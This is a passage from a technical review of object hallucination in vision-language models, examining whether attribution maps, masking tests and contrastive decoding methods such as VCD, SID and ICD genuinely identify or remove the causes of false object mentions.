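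Much of this gain probably comes from GPT-5's knowledge, not from the diagnosis. The "unknown fact" branch contributed the most in most settings, and in that branch GPT-5 is given the question and provides evidence for answering it, which can amount to giving the answer. A system that always assumed a missing fact would also choose the right branch for more than half of the ordinary plant and animal questions. The reported results only compare accuracy before and after the help. One could measure the value of the diagnosis by providing GPT-5's facts for every question, or by assigning the four kinds of help at random, and seeing how much of the gain remained.

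### Deciding when to intervene

Even within one caption, only some words may need repair. Contrastive decoding usually adjusts every word, which can spoil correct ones. CHASD limits this risk by acting only when the model is uncertain. *HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to decide when to act.

They had Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B each describe 5,000 COCO images, used CHAIR to mark the false nouns, and recorded each model's attention at every token leading up to each noun. The detector, a small neural network, receives the image's share of attention in each of 1,152 attention heads, along with four overall measures, such as the attention to the prompt and how widely attention spreads. The system turns contrastive decoding on when the detector's risk score stays above an upper threshold and off when the score stays below a lower one.

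The models attended less to the prompt and to their own earlier text before a false noun than before a correct one, and their attention was more scattered. This fits LVLMs-Saliency's finding that hallucinated words depend too little on recent text. Attention to the image was lower in the early layers but higher in the middle and late ones, so low attention to the image isn't a reliable sign of hallucination here either.

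In a separate test, the detector for Qwen3-VL caught 86% of the passages that led to a false noun and wrongly flagged 13% of the normal ones. In use it was much less selective, with contrastive decoding active at about 70% of the steps. Hu and colleagues therefore checked whether the timing mattered by switching it on for 70% of the steps at random or in a fixed cycle. The table averages five contrastive methods on 100 images:

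| Contrastive decoding active | Named objects that were absent | Captions with an absent object | Real objects mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 14.5% | 37.0% | 38.8% |
| At every step | 13.1% | 36.4% | 40.7% |
| At 70% of steps, random | 14.6% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| At 70% of steps, fixed cycle | 14.7% | 36.5% | 41.0% |
| When the detector signals risk | 12.3% | 32.4% | 44.8% |

The detector did better than both controls on all three measures, so its timing seems to help, although 100 images is a small sample.

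The benefit over ordinary decoding is less clear. In the main test, with Qwen3-VL on 500 COCO images, 31.2% to 38.8% of captions mentioned an absent object when a contrastive method acted at every step. HALMES lowered the range to 29.0%–31.8%, but plain beam search already achieved 30.8%. HALMES did better than beam search on the share of named objects that were absent (about 11% compared with 13.4%). On 300 AMBER images, every version of HALMES produced more captions with a false object (37.3% to 40.0%) than beam search did (35.3%). On Qwen3-VL, HALMES therefore seems mainly to undo harm from contrastive decoding. InternVL3.5 benefited more on AMBER, where adding HALMES to VCD lowered the share of captions with a false object from 38.7% to 28.0%, compared with 34.3% for ordinary sampling.

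## Whether attribution maps find causes

Researchers on every side of this debate use maps and masks to support their accounts of hallucination. The main objection to this evidence is that a region can affect an answer without causing the error in it. Suppose a VLM confuses a clock's two hands and reads half past two as ten past six. Removing the clock would change the answer, and a good map would highlight the clock, but neither result would explain the mistake.

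### Attention as explanation

A similar dispute began over text classifiers, where people often presented attention weights as the reason for a prediction. According to *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), shuffling a trained model's attention weights often barely changed its output, and very different weights could give practically the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. As *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) recounts, they found that uniform weights worked about as well as learned ones on some datasets, so those tasks were a poor test of attention. They also found that a simpler model did better with the learned weights, which suggests that the weights contain information about the words. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) separately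 examines whether a weight correctly indicates that a word supports or opposes the prediction. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that the debate never settled the question.

### Whether sharp attention means a correct answer

People often take a sharply focused attention map as a sign that a VLM's answer is trustworthy. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They averaged each layer's attention from the answer to the image and measured its sharpness by its entropy, which is low when attention is concentrated, and by the number of separate clusters among the most attended patches.

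Neither measure predicted whether an answer was correct. Over 3,090 questions about object existence, counting, spatial relations and open-ended reasoning, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of clusters (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036).

They also compared several signals by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's adversarial questions were:

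| Signal | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Sharpness of attention | 0.503 |
| Classifier trained on the attention maps of all 32 layers | 0.725 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 |
| Classifier trained on the hidden state of the best layer | 0.956 |

The attention maps therefore contain some information about correctness, but their sharpness doesn't capture it. The hidden states contain much more, at least in LLaVA and Qwen2-VL (0.971). In PaliGemma, the hidden-state classifier reached only 0.738.

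The near-zero correlation may also come from two opposite effects cancelling out. Xu and colleagues found that errors were associated with scattered gradient maps when the object was present, but with concentrated maps when it was absent. Attention may follow the same pattern. Analysing questions about present and absent objects separately would test this.

Mann and colleagues also masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, which lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is necessary for extracting visual features, even though its shape doesn't indicate whether the answer is right. But they don't report the effect of masking a random 30% of patches, so part of the drop could come from losing almost a third of the picture.

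The researchers did use a random control when they disabled individual neurons. In LLaVA's layer 31, zeroing the five neurons that best predicted correctness lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%, a difference of four answers out of 200, while zeroing five random neurons left it unchanged. PaliGemma's accuracy fell by only one point when they zeroed about half of the neurons in one layer, so the LLaVA result is weak evidence about other models.

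An attention map can identify the relevant region without helping to explain the error. When asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, PaliGemma wrongly answered "no", but its attention formed a single tight cluster on the dog. Of 100 wrong answers inspected from LLaVA, about 15 had attention concentrated on the right object.

### How masking tests can mislead

Hiding a region also adds something to the picture, and the model may respond to the addition. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm and gave it to ResNet-50, an image classifier. Whichever parts they hid, the classifier gave a wrong answer, such as "crossword puzzle", probably because of the pattern of black squares. Hiding random regions changed its predictions about as often as hiding the regions an attribution method picked.

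A vision transformer, the type of network LLaVA's CLIP encoder uses, did much better when the researchers removed the hidden patches' tokens instead of painting the patches black. It usually kept its original answer or gave a related one, and the regions the attribution method picked now clearly mattered more than random ones.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain why unfamiliar inputs are a problem even when the effect on the output is real. A model's response to a kind of input that was absent from its training data depends partly on its random starting weights, so a test that uses such inputs measures more than what the model has learned. For text classifiers, they addressed this by including inputs with most of the words removed in the training data. This made the classifiers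 much more robust to masking and lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average. The equivalent for an existing VLM would be extra training on masked images, but the results would then describe the retrained model instead of the original.

The result can also depend on what replaces the hidden region. A grey fill removes everything, while blurring keeps rough colours and shapes. If a patch of papaya leads a model to write "orange", a blurred copy may still be orange enough to have the same effect. Blurring could then suggest that the patch isn't the cause, even though a grey fill would change the answer. Replacing an image token with a zero vector isn't equivalent to blanking the patch, because the encoder and connector would produce a different token for a blank patch.

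*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compared different fills for the unselected pixels in ten images while keeping the same selected pixels visible. The image encoder's summary vector had an average cosine similarity to that of the original image of 0.740 with a grey fill and 0.918 with a blurred copy of the image. With the blurred fill, the same selected pixels seem to hold much more of the relevant information.

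The shape of the mask can also affect the attribution. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) points out that a mask cut exactly to an object's outline can leave a recognisable silhouette. For example, a grey mask in the shape of a fork still looks like a fork on a white tablecloth. A rectangular mask avoids this but may cover neighbouring objects.

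*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tries seven fills on each image and keeps the one that best removes the chosen concept, as judged by SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. A simpler safeguard is to report results for several fills and rely only on conclusions that hold for all of them.

Masking one region at a time can miss a cause when either of two regions is enough to produce the same word. Suppose a plate and a folded napkin can each lead a VLM to write "fork". The probability of "fork" is 0.80 with both visible, 0.78 without the plate, 0.77 without the napkin and 0.10 without either. Masking each region separately would suggest that neither matters.

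Image classifiers can fairly often recognize an object from any one of several separate parts of a photograph. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for small groups of patches that gave a classifier at least 90% of the confidence it had with the full image. About 18% of the photographs had two or more such groups with no patches in common, and one photograph of a goldfinch had three. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) also reports that a small patch was sometimes enough to identify the object, even though removing that patch didn't lower the classifier's confidence.

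In a VLM, an image region and the text may each be enough to cause the same hallucination. If a kitchen in the image and the word "kitchen" in the caption can each produce "microwave", masking the kitchen while keeping the caption fixed may have no effect. *Same Attention, Different Truths* attributes every word that survives masking to the language prior, so its test can overlook a region that could have caused the error by itself.

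The last problem is that some methods, such as EAGLE and that of Xing and colleagues, choose a map by optimising the same score later used to evaluate it. Search alone can produce good scores. Hase and colleagues compared attribution methods for text classifiers with a random search that used the same amount of compute. Only their own search algorithm consistently did better than the random search.

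A search over many regions is also likely to find one that changes the answer by accident. Suppose each of 64 regions, when hidden on its own, has a 2% chance of reversing the answer for reasons unrelated to the region's content. If these chances are independent, hiding at least one of the regions will reverse the answer 73% of the time (1 − 0.98⁶⁴).

Scores on masking tests can improve even when the explanations stay the same. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly raised a text model's scores on two such tests without changing its predictions or explanations for ordinary inputs. Their method worked because masked inputs look different from ordinary ones, so a model can treat them differently.

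### Comparing with random regions

Hiding random regions of the same size shows how much of an effect comes from masking in general. Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, used this control to test a module they had added to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which extracts visual evidence while the model reasons. They measured accuracy on V\* Bench, a set of questions about fine details and relative positions in images:

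| Regions masked | Accuracy | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.8% | |
| Random | 77.7% | −6.1 points |
| Most attended by the module | 36.5% | −47.3 points |

Both tests masked the same number of regions, so about 41 points of the drop depend on which regions were masked. This is strong evidence that the module finds regions the model needs. The result doesn't show that ordinary attention maps would do as well, because the researchers trained the module partly by rewarding it for matching a relevance map from another model.

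The experiment also provides little evidence about hallucination. Accuracy falls when masking turns correct answers into wrong ones, so the large drop shows that the regions matter for correct answers. Showing that a region causes errors would require masking it and finding that wrong answers become correct, or at least that the false words become less likely.

In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) use stricter controls for models that answer questions about documents, audio and video. OmniTrace ranks passages, images or seconds of a recording by the total attention they receive from each sentence of the answer. To test a ranking, the researchers keep the answer fixed, hide the top-ranked parts and compare the drop in the answer's log-probability with the drop from hiding the same number of random parts. They also test the effect of hiding everything except the selected parts. Some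 of the comparison methods were fitted using the same hiding procedure as the test, so the researchers treat those methods' scores as a practical upper limit.

They also check whether hiding the parts of the input linked to one sentence affects that sentence more than the rest of the answer, since a region can be important to everything the model writes. On audio questions with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, hiding the seconds whose content most resembled a sentence lowered that sentence's log-probability per token by 0.031 more than hiding random seconds did, but by only 0.005 more than it lowered the other sentences. For OmniTrace's selections, the two differences were 0.110 and 0.084. In a caption with a hallucinated fork, the equivalent check would compare the drop for "fork" with the drop for correct words such as "broccoli".

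### Using masks to detect hallucinations

*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines masking with a measure of how attention changes from layer to layer. For each object word, its method, CADMP, calculates the KL divergence between each layer's image attention and the previous layer's. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attention shifted more for hallucinated objects than for real ones, especially around layers 8 to 16.

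CADMP takes the attention map from just before the largest shift and masks the most attended 30% of the image with grey. A small neural network then uses the shifts and the word's probabilities before and after masking to predict whether the object is hallucinated.

Wen and colleagues expect masking to affect hallucinated words less than correct ones, because hallucinated words depend less on the image. EAZY relies on the opposite expectation, that removing a few highly attended tokens removes false objects more readily than real ones. The two methods may be detecting different kinds of error, but part of the conflict could also arise because CADMP subtracts the new probability from the old one, and hallucinated words often start with a low probability. A false word that falls from 0.30 to 0.06 loses 80% of its probability, while a correct word that falls from 0.90 to 0.60 loses only a third,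 but the correct word has the larger drop by subtraction (0.30 compared with 0.24).

In any case, most of CADMP's performance comes from the attention shifts. The table gives AUROC for detecting hallucinated objects in captions of COCO images. The first column uses only the original probability of the word, which is also one of the inputs to the masking part of CADMP:

| Model | Original probability | Masking part | Attention shifts | Both parts |
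| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.715 | 0.728 | 0.857 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.636 | 0.661 | 0.803 | 0.826 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | 0.618 | 0.578 | 0.863 | 0.871 |

Masking improves detection only slightly over the original probability in the first two models, and in InternVL the masking part does worse than the original probability. Wen and colleagues compared their masks with random, central and least-attended masks of the same size, and theirs gave the best detection. They conclude that the benefit comes from removing the evidence the model attended to. But for LLaVA, the whole masking step raises AUROC by less than 0.02, so the choice of region can have only a small effect. Masking from 10% to 50% of the image also gave nearly the same result.

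The attention shifts predict hallucinations well, but nobody has shown that the shifts cause them. A model might redistribute its attention because it is uncertain about an object, and uncertainty alone is a good predictor in these tests. On POPE, the entropy of LLaVA-1.5-7B's output had an AUROC of 0.811, almost the same as CADMP's 0.814. Mann and colleagues reported only 0.502 for output entropy in predicting the same model's errors on the adversarial questions. The two studies may have used different questions or definitions of an error, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on at least one of the baselines.

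### Maps that highlight absent objects

A map can also highlight a region unrelated to the word being explained. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) made attribution maps for the word "sheep" on a photograph of a horse and a dog. Standard methods still highlighted the animals. The study used CLIP, SigLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion 2, none of which writes text.

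Their explanation is that many attribution methods compute a map that depends linearly, or nearly so, on the vector for the word. If a and b are the vectors for "dog" and "sheep", both of length 1, and θ is the angle between them, then

b = cos θ · a + r,

where r is the part of "sheep" that has nothing in common with "dog". Because the method is linear, the map for "sheep" equals cos θ times the map for "dog", plus a map for r. Across all pairs of ImageNet class names, cos θ averaged 0.59 and was never zero. The map for an absent object therefore always contains a copy of the map for the present one, though the second part may cancel some of it.

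Bilgiç and colleagues scored how well maps for present and absent objects matched the outline of the object in the image. With one gradient-based method on CLIP, maps for present objects scored 48.7% and maps for absent objects scored 44.9%. They then removed from each word's vector the parts it shares with related concepts, such as similar-looking objects and things that often appear in the same scenes. The scores changed to 51.3% and 43.0%, which roughly doubled the gap, but maps for absent objects still matched the object in the image fairly well.

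The same argument should apply to the logit lens and TAM's raw map, which score image tokens with the output matrix's row for the word. If the rows for "fork" and "spoon" overlap, a real spoon will appear on the map for "fork". The part the rows share can't explain why the model chose "fork" over "spoon", because it raises the logits of both words. Mapping the difference between the two logits would cancel much of it. How much the rows overlap in a model like LLaVA would need to be measured.

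### A test that could settle the question

More realistic edits would avoid some of the problems with grey masks. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) uses an image generator to replace an object with one that rarely appears in such scenes, which leaves no hole in the picture. Editing can also leave traces, as Huang and colleagues suspected when removing objects increased hallucinations. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) controls for such traces by also running the editor with an instruction to preserve the image. It then compares removing objects that are relevant to the question with removing objects that aren't.

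A test of what causes a hallucinated "fork" could combine these controls. It would keep the earlier text of the caption fixed and measure the log-probability of selected words after each edit:

| Edit | Word measured | If the region caused "fork" | If any disturbance removes "fork" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the region the map blames | "fork" | Large drop | Large drop |
| Remove random regions of the same size and shape | "fork" | Small drop | Large drop |
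| Run the editor without removing anything | "fork" | Little change | Possibly a large drop |
| Remove the region the map blames | Correct words | Small drop | Depends on how stable they are |

If removing the suspected region lowers the probability of "fork" far more than removing a typical random region does, but barely changes the probability of "broccoli", that is good evidence that the region specifically supports "fork".

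When a method searches for the region, as EAGLE does, researchers should also run the search on correct answers and count how often it turns a "no" into a false "yes".

Each of the existing experiments lacks part of this design. EAZY's doesn't include random positions, and EAGLE's doesn't include correct answers. Wen and colleagues masked random regions, but they did so to compare how well their detector worked, not to find out which regions produced the false words.

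The same comparison can test whether the text is the cause. If "fork" stays almost as likely after removing either the suspected region or random regions, the next step would be to replace "plate" in the earlier caption, then replace other words instead as a control. The plate in the image and the word "plate" might each be enough to produce "fork", so the test should also remove both together.

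## Whether contrastive decoding removes the cause it names

Contrastive decoding needs controls as much as masking does. If changes unrelated to the language prior raise the score just as much, a higher score isn't evidence that the subtraction removes the prior. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue that two such changes explain the gains of VCD, ICD and SID on POPE: the subtraction moves answers toward "yes", and the plausibility constraint makes sampling behave like greedy decoding.

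### A shift toward "yes"

To study the first change alone, they ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding on two sets of POPE questions. The model says "yes" too rarely on the first set and too often on the second. The last two columns follow from the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers:

| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Present objects recognised, of 1,500 | "Yes" to absent objects, of 1,500 |
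| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO images, random | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 1,145 | 32 |
| | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 1,275 | 117 |
| GQA images, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 1,274 | 347 |
| | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 1,370 | 530 |

VCD again increased this model's hallucinations. Accuracy rose on the first set, but only because the model recognised more of the objects that were present. SID had the same effects, but they were smaller.

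The shift comes from the damaged input. Given only the noisy COCO images, the model answered "yes" to 28.2% of the questions, and subtracting a prediction that leans toward "no" pushes the answer toward "yes". Yin and colleagues think the noise hides objects. In one picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly counted four uncut fruits. As they added noise, the count fell to three, two and then zero, and VCD still gave four. If the language prior had produced the "four", the count should have stayed at four as the noise increased.

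The same effect can suppress justified caution. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) told nine VLMs to admit when they couldn't answer a question. The instruction usually had a stronger effect when the image was noisy, so subtracting the prediction made from the noisy image turned some justified refusals into wrong answers. Their remedy applies the contrast to predictions made without the instruction, then adds the instruction's effect at its original strength.

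The shift isn't always toward "yes", however. In *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Jo, Bae and Kim, 2026), LLaVA-1.5 recognised 89% of the present objects without VCD, compared with 76% in the first row above. VCD lowered the share to 85%, and the precision and recall imply that false "yes" answers to the adversarial questions fell from about 459 to 324. The direction of the shift seems to depend on how readily the model says "yes" without VCD, which can vary with details such as the prompt.

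### Methods designed to do nothing about hallucination

If a shift toward "yes" explains VCD's gains, a method that only shifts answers should do as well. Yin and colleagues built two. The first adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The second changes a "no" to a "yes" whenever the two probabilities are close, which amounts to lowering the bar for "yes" by a fixed amount. These are the accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding on COCO images:

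| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| SID | 87.9% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| Close answers changed to "yes" | 89.6% | 87.3% | 83.6% |

The second empty method matched or beat VCD on all three versions. Like VCD, it lowered accuracy on the adversarial GQA questions, from 80.9% to 76.4%. VCD's gains on POPE are therefore not evidence that it removes hallucinations, although similar scores don't prove that the two methods work in the same way.

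The plausibility constraint matters when the baseline is sampling. When asked about a cell phone that wasn't there, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would answer "yes" about once in eleven runs. With β at its usual 0.1, the constraint drops any answer less than a tenth as likely as the top one. The cutoff here is 9.12%, so the model always answers "no". On any yes-or-no question, the constraint turns sampling into greedy decoding if the less likely answer has a probability below about 9.1%.

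When Yin and colleagues applied the constraint without subtraction, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the adversarial GQA questions rose from 75.1% to 76.3%. SID also reached 76.3%, and VCD reached 76.4%. The constraint accounted for less of the gain on the random COCO questions, where it raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.4%, while VCD reached 87.8%. VCD also gave more "yes" answers on these questions (46.4% instead of 39.8%), so the constraint and the increase in "yes" answers can together explain its result there.

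The ICD results need checking. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO and A-OKVQA images, ICD's accuracy, F1 and share of "yes" answers are identical to those for the constraint alone in all six comparisons. Either ICD's subtraction changed almost no answers, or someone copied one set of figures over the other.

### Looking inside the model

Benchmark scores can't show whether the subtraction targets hallucinations, so Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, measured it inside LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images. Let m be the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" with the normal input, and m′ the same margin with the damaged input. At the usual strength, contrastive decoding adds the shift

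Δ = m − m′

to the normal margin. The researchers also read both margins at every layer with the logit lens.

They then took the questions that the model had answered with "yes", which included 3,453 correct answers and about 260 hallucinations. A method that corrects hallucinations should push the false answers toward "no" and leave the true ones alone. In the table, an AUC above 0.5 means that false "yes" answers tend to get a stronger push toward "no" than true ones:

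| Method | AUC | Average shift, false "yes" | Average shift, true "yes" | False "yes" answers pushed further toward "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's AUC is indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.55). ICD pushes answers in the right direction by 0.17 on average, but the median margin is 3.16, so this will rarely change an answer. SID scores above chance because it pushes false answers toward "yes" less strongly than true ones.

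The test can detect a selective shift. Bendre and colleagues trained a classifier on LLaVA-1.5-7B's hidden states to predict whether the object was present, and a shift based on the classifier's predictions had an AUC of 0.885. The hidden states therefore often contain information that could separate the model's false "yes" answers from its true ones. This supports the view that models leave evidence unused, but VCD doesn't recover that evidence.

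### Why the subtraction cancels the signal

A simplified model shows what goes wrong. Suppose the normal margin is m = p + b, where p is the evidence about the object and b is the model's general lean toward "yes". Damaging the input leaves a share k of the evidence and may change the lean to b′, so m′ = kp + b′. The shift is then

Δ = (1 − k)p + (b − b′).

VCD's rationale requires the damage to destroy the evidence (k near 0) and leave the lean unchanged (b′ = b). If the damaged input still reveals the object, k is close to 1 and the first term is close to 0, leaving mostly b − b′, which is the same for every question. For example, if p is 2 with a fork and −2 without one, k is 0.8, and the damage lowers the lean by 3, both answers move toward "yes" by similar amounts, 3.4 with a fork and 2.6 without one.

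This fits ICD best, because ICD leaves the image intact. A classifier trained on the hidden states from ICD's damaged run still predicted whether the object was present, with an AUC of 0.940. The AUC was 0.777 for VCD and 0.799 for SID, compared with 0.958 for the normal run at layer 8. Noise therefore destroys much of the evidence, so cancellation can't be the whole reason VCD fails.

The other reason may be that p reflects the model's reading of the image, which can be wrong. If a papaya looks like an apple, p is positive for "apple". Noise weakens this false evidence as well as true evidence, so the subtraction strengthens both. The 96.5% figure is consistent with this, because noise lowered the "yes" margin for nearly all of the hallucinations. Errors that came only from the language prior shouldn't depend on a clear image. However, part of the drop may come from the model's general tendency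 to say "no" to noisy images.

### The same constant for every question

The comparison of false and true "yes" answers leaves out the roughly 1,050 objects that were present but that the model missed, and VCD could still help by correcting those. Bendre and colleagues tested this by replacing the shift with one constant for all 9,000 questions. A constant carries no information about any image, yet adding 0.84 to every margin gave 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, 85.89% for SID, and 85.04% for both VCD and ICD.

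The constant 0.84 was chosen because it worked best on these same questions, which gives it a small advantage. A constant equal to VCD's average shift needs no search and still scored 86.48%, and one equal to SID's average shift scored 86.43%. Both methods scored lower than these constants, so varying the shift from question to question made them less accurate on this benchmark. ICD scored 0.11 points higher than a constant equal to its average shift.

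The comparison slightly favors the unmodified model, because the researchers tuned its threshold but not those of the contrastive methods. SID pushes true answers toward "yes" more strongly than false ones, so with its own tuned threshold it might beat the unmodified model. Tuning both would show whether the subtraction adds any useful information.

### Captions

A shift toward "yes" can't explain gains on captions, so Bendre and colleagues ran separate controls on 500 COCO images. The table gives the share of captions that mention an absent object. VCD and SID include the plausibility constraint at its usual setting:

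| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |
| Random noise instead of VCD's shift | 51.4% | not tested | not tested |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models. The constraint alone beat VCD on each of them, so VCD's subtraction seems to undo some or all of the constraint's benefit.

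In long texts, sampling with the constraint still differs from greedy decoding. Bendre and colleagues measured how much the vocabulary of LLaVA-1.5-7B's sampled and greedy answers overlapped, where 1 means the same set of tokens. The overlap was 0.34 without the constraint, 0.41 at the usual setting and 0.97 at the strictest. At the usual setting, the benefit probably comes mostly from removing unlikely tokens.

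The noise control replaced VCD's adjustments with random numbers of the same mean and spread and kept the constraint. It scored two points higher than the constraint alone, but this is probably chance, since there is no reason to expect noise to help. It's unclear whether each candidate word received its own random number. If all the words at a step shared one, the softmax would cancel it and the test would only repeat the constraint-alone condition. Either way, VCD did worse than a method with no useful contrast.

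SID is a partial exception. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, it raised the logits of real objects relative to those of false ones in all three models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the logits of real objects rose by 0.51 on average, while those of false objects fell by 0.19. Bendre and colleagues mainly count whether each logit rises or falls, but the choice of word depends only on the differences between logits, and SID changed those in the right direction. Its captions were still no better than those from greedy decoding.

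### Measuring the contrast directly

Bendre and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis inside the model covers one VLM, three methods and only yes-or-no questions. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the evidence with a test that removes the bias toward "yes". They made 2,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one object that is in a COCO image and four that aren't, and checked whether the subtraction raised the true option's logit more than it raised the false options' logits on average. They rotated the options so that each appeared once under every letter.

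The researchers chose this format partly because captions can change indirectly. Five contrastive methods all made LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions more descriptive. When the researchers added adjectives and colours, but no objects, to the start of 120 captions, the share of continuations that mentioned an object that wasn't in the image rose from 20.0% to 31.7%.

Besides the three methods that Bendre and colleagues studied, they tested AvisC, whose damaged run keeps only the image tokens that receive unusually high attention. The accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B use sampling:

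| Method | Questions where the contrast favoured the true object | Accuracy | Accuracy with three times the contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD again failed, but the results for ICD and AvisC seem to contradict the sceptics. A simpler explanation could be that damaging the input only made the model less confident. If it halved every logit, for example, the contrast would multiply the normal logits by 1.5 (2 − 0.5). This would favour the true object whenever the model already did and, as with AGLA and Fox, make sampling less random without adding evidence. A greedy baseline would distinguish between the two explanations.

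AvisC's results on POPE suggest that the choice of baseline matters. With sampling, AvisC raised the share of present objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered false "yes" answers from 8.1% to 7.0% of absent objects. Chen and colleagues take the improvement on both measures as a sign of genuine correction. But the same model did better on both with plain greedy decoding, at 76.7% and 5.7%. These two figures are calculated from Bendre and colleagues' counts, which also cover all three versions of POPE's COCO questions.

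### Variants that act on attention

Some newer contrastive methods change where the damage occurs. CHASD, which adds noise to the most attended patches, did beat greedy decoding on POPE. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *ASCD*, instead build both predictions by changing attention. They found that VCD's and ICD's damaged runs slightly reduce attention to the image and increase attention to the text. ASCD makes a similar change deliberately:

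1. Using 500 sample images, it finds the attention heads that most favour text over the image.
2. In one run, it strengthens attention in these heads to emphasise the image.
3. In a second run, it weakens attention to the few image tokens that receive the most.
4. It subtracts the second prediction from the first with the usual contrastive formula and the plausibility constraint.

With ASCD instead of greedy decoding, the share of captions that mention an absent object fell from 53.2% to 35.6% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 31.2% to 24.4% in Qwen2.5-VL. VCD raised LLaVA's share to 56.8%. ASCD also worked better with its selected heads than with the same number of random heads, and better with the most attended tokens than with random tokens. The main results don't include caption length or the share of real objects mentioned, so they don't show whether the captions also became less complete.

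The POPE gain looks like the shift that Yin and colleagues describe. ASCD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's greedy accuracy from 85.4% to 86.5%, a gain no larger than a constant achieves. The reported accuracy and F1 imply that the model recognised more of the present objects (about 84% instead of 77%) but also said "yes" to more of the absent ones (about 11% instead of 6%).

Attention-space Contrastive Guidance (ACG), the method from Jo and colleagues, needs only one run of the model. In each layer, it computes the attention output for the current token twice, once normally (O) and once with the image tokens masked (O′). It takes the difference O − O′, removes the part that points in the same direction as O′, and adds the rest to O, scaled by a strength γ. O′ still contains some image information because earlier layers have already passed it to the text tokens. ACG takes 1.19 times as long as ordinary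 decoding, compared with 1.97 times for VCD.

On POPE, ACG shifted LLaVA-1.5 the other way, toward "no". With ACG, the model recognised 80% of the present objects, down from 89%. Its accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.2% on the adversarial questions but fell from 89.4% to 88.3% on the random ones. Using a negative constant might have the same effect.

The caption results are stronger, but the main comparison overstates them. Jo and colleagues report that 18.3% of the objects that the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 named were not in the image, and that ACG lowered this to 4.8%. They say they used greedy decoding throughout, but another experiment in the same paper gives 12.1% for the unmodified model. Greedy decoding also gave lower rates elsewhere, with 13.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) and 15.4% for LLaVA-1.5 in tests by Yu and colleagues. The 18.3% is closer to the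 17.3% that Bendre and colleagues got with sampling.

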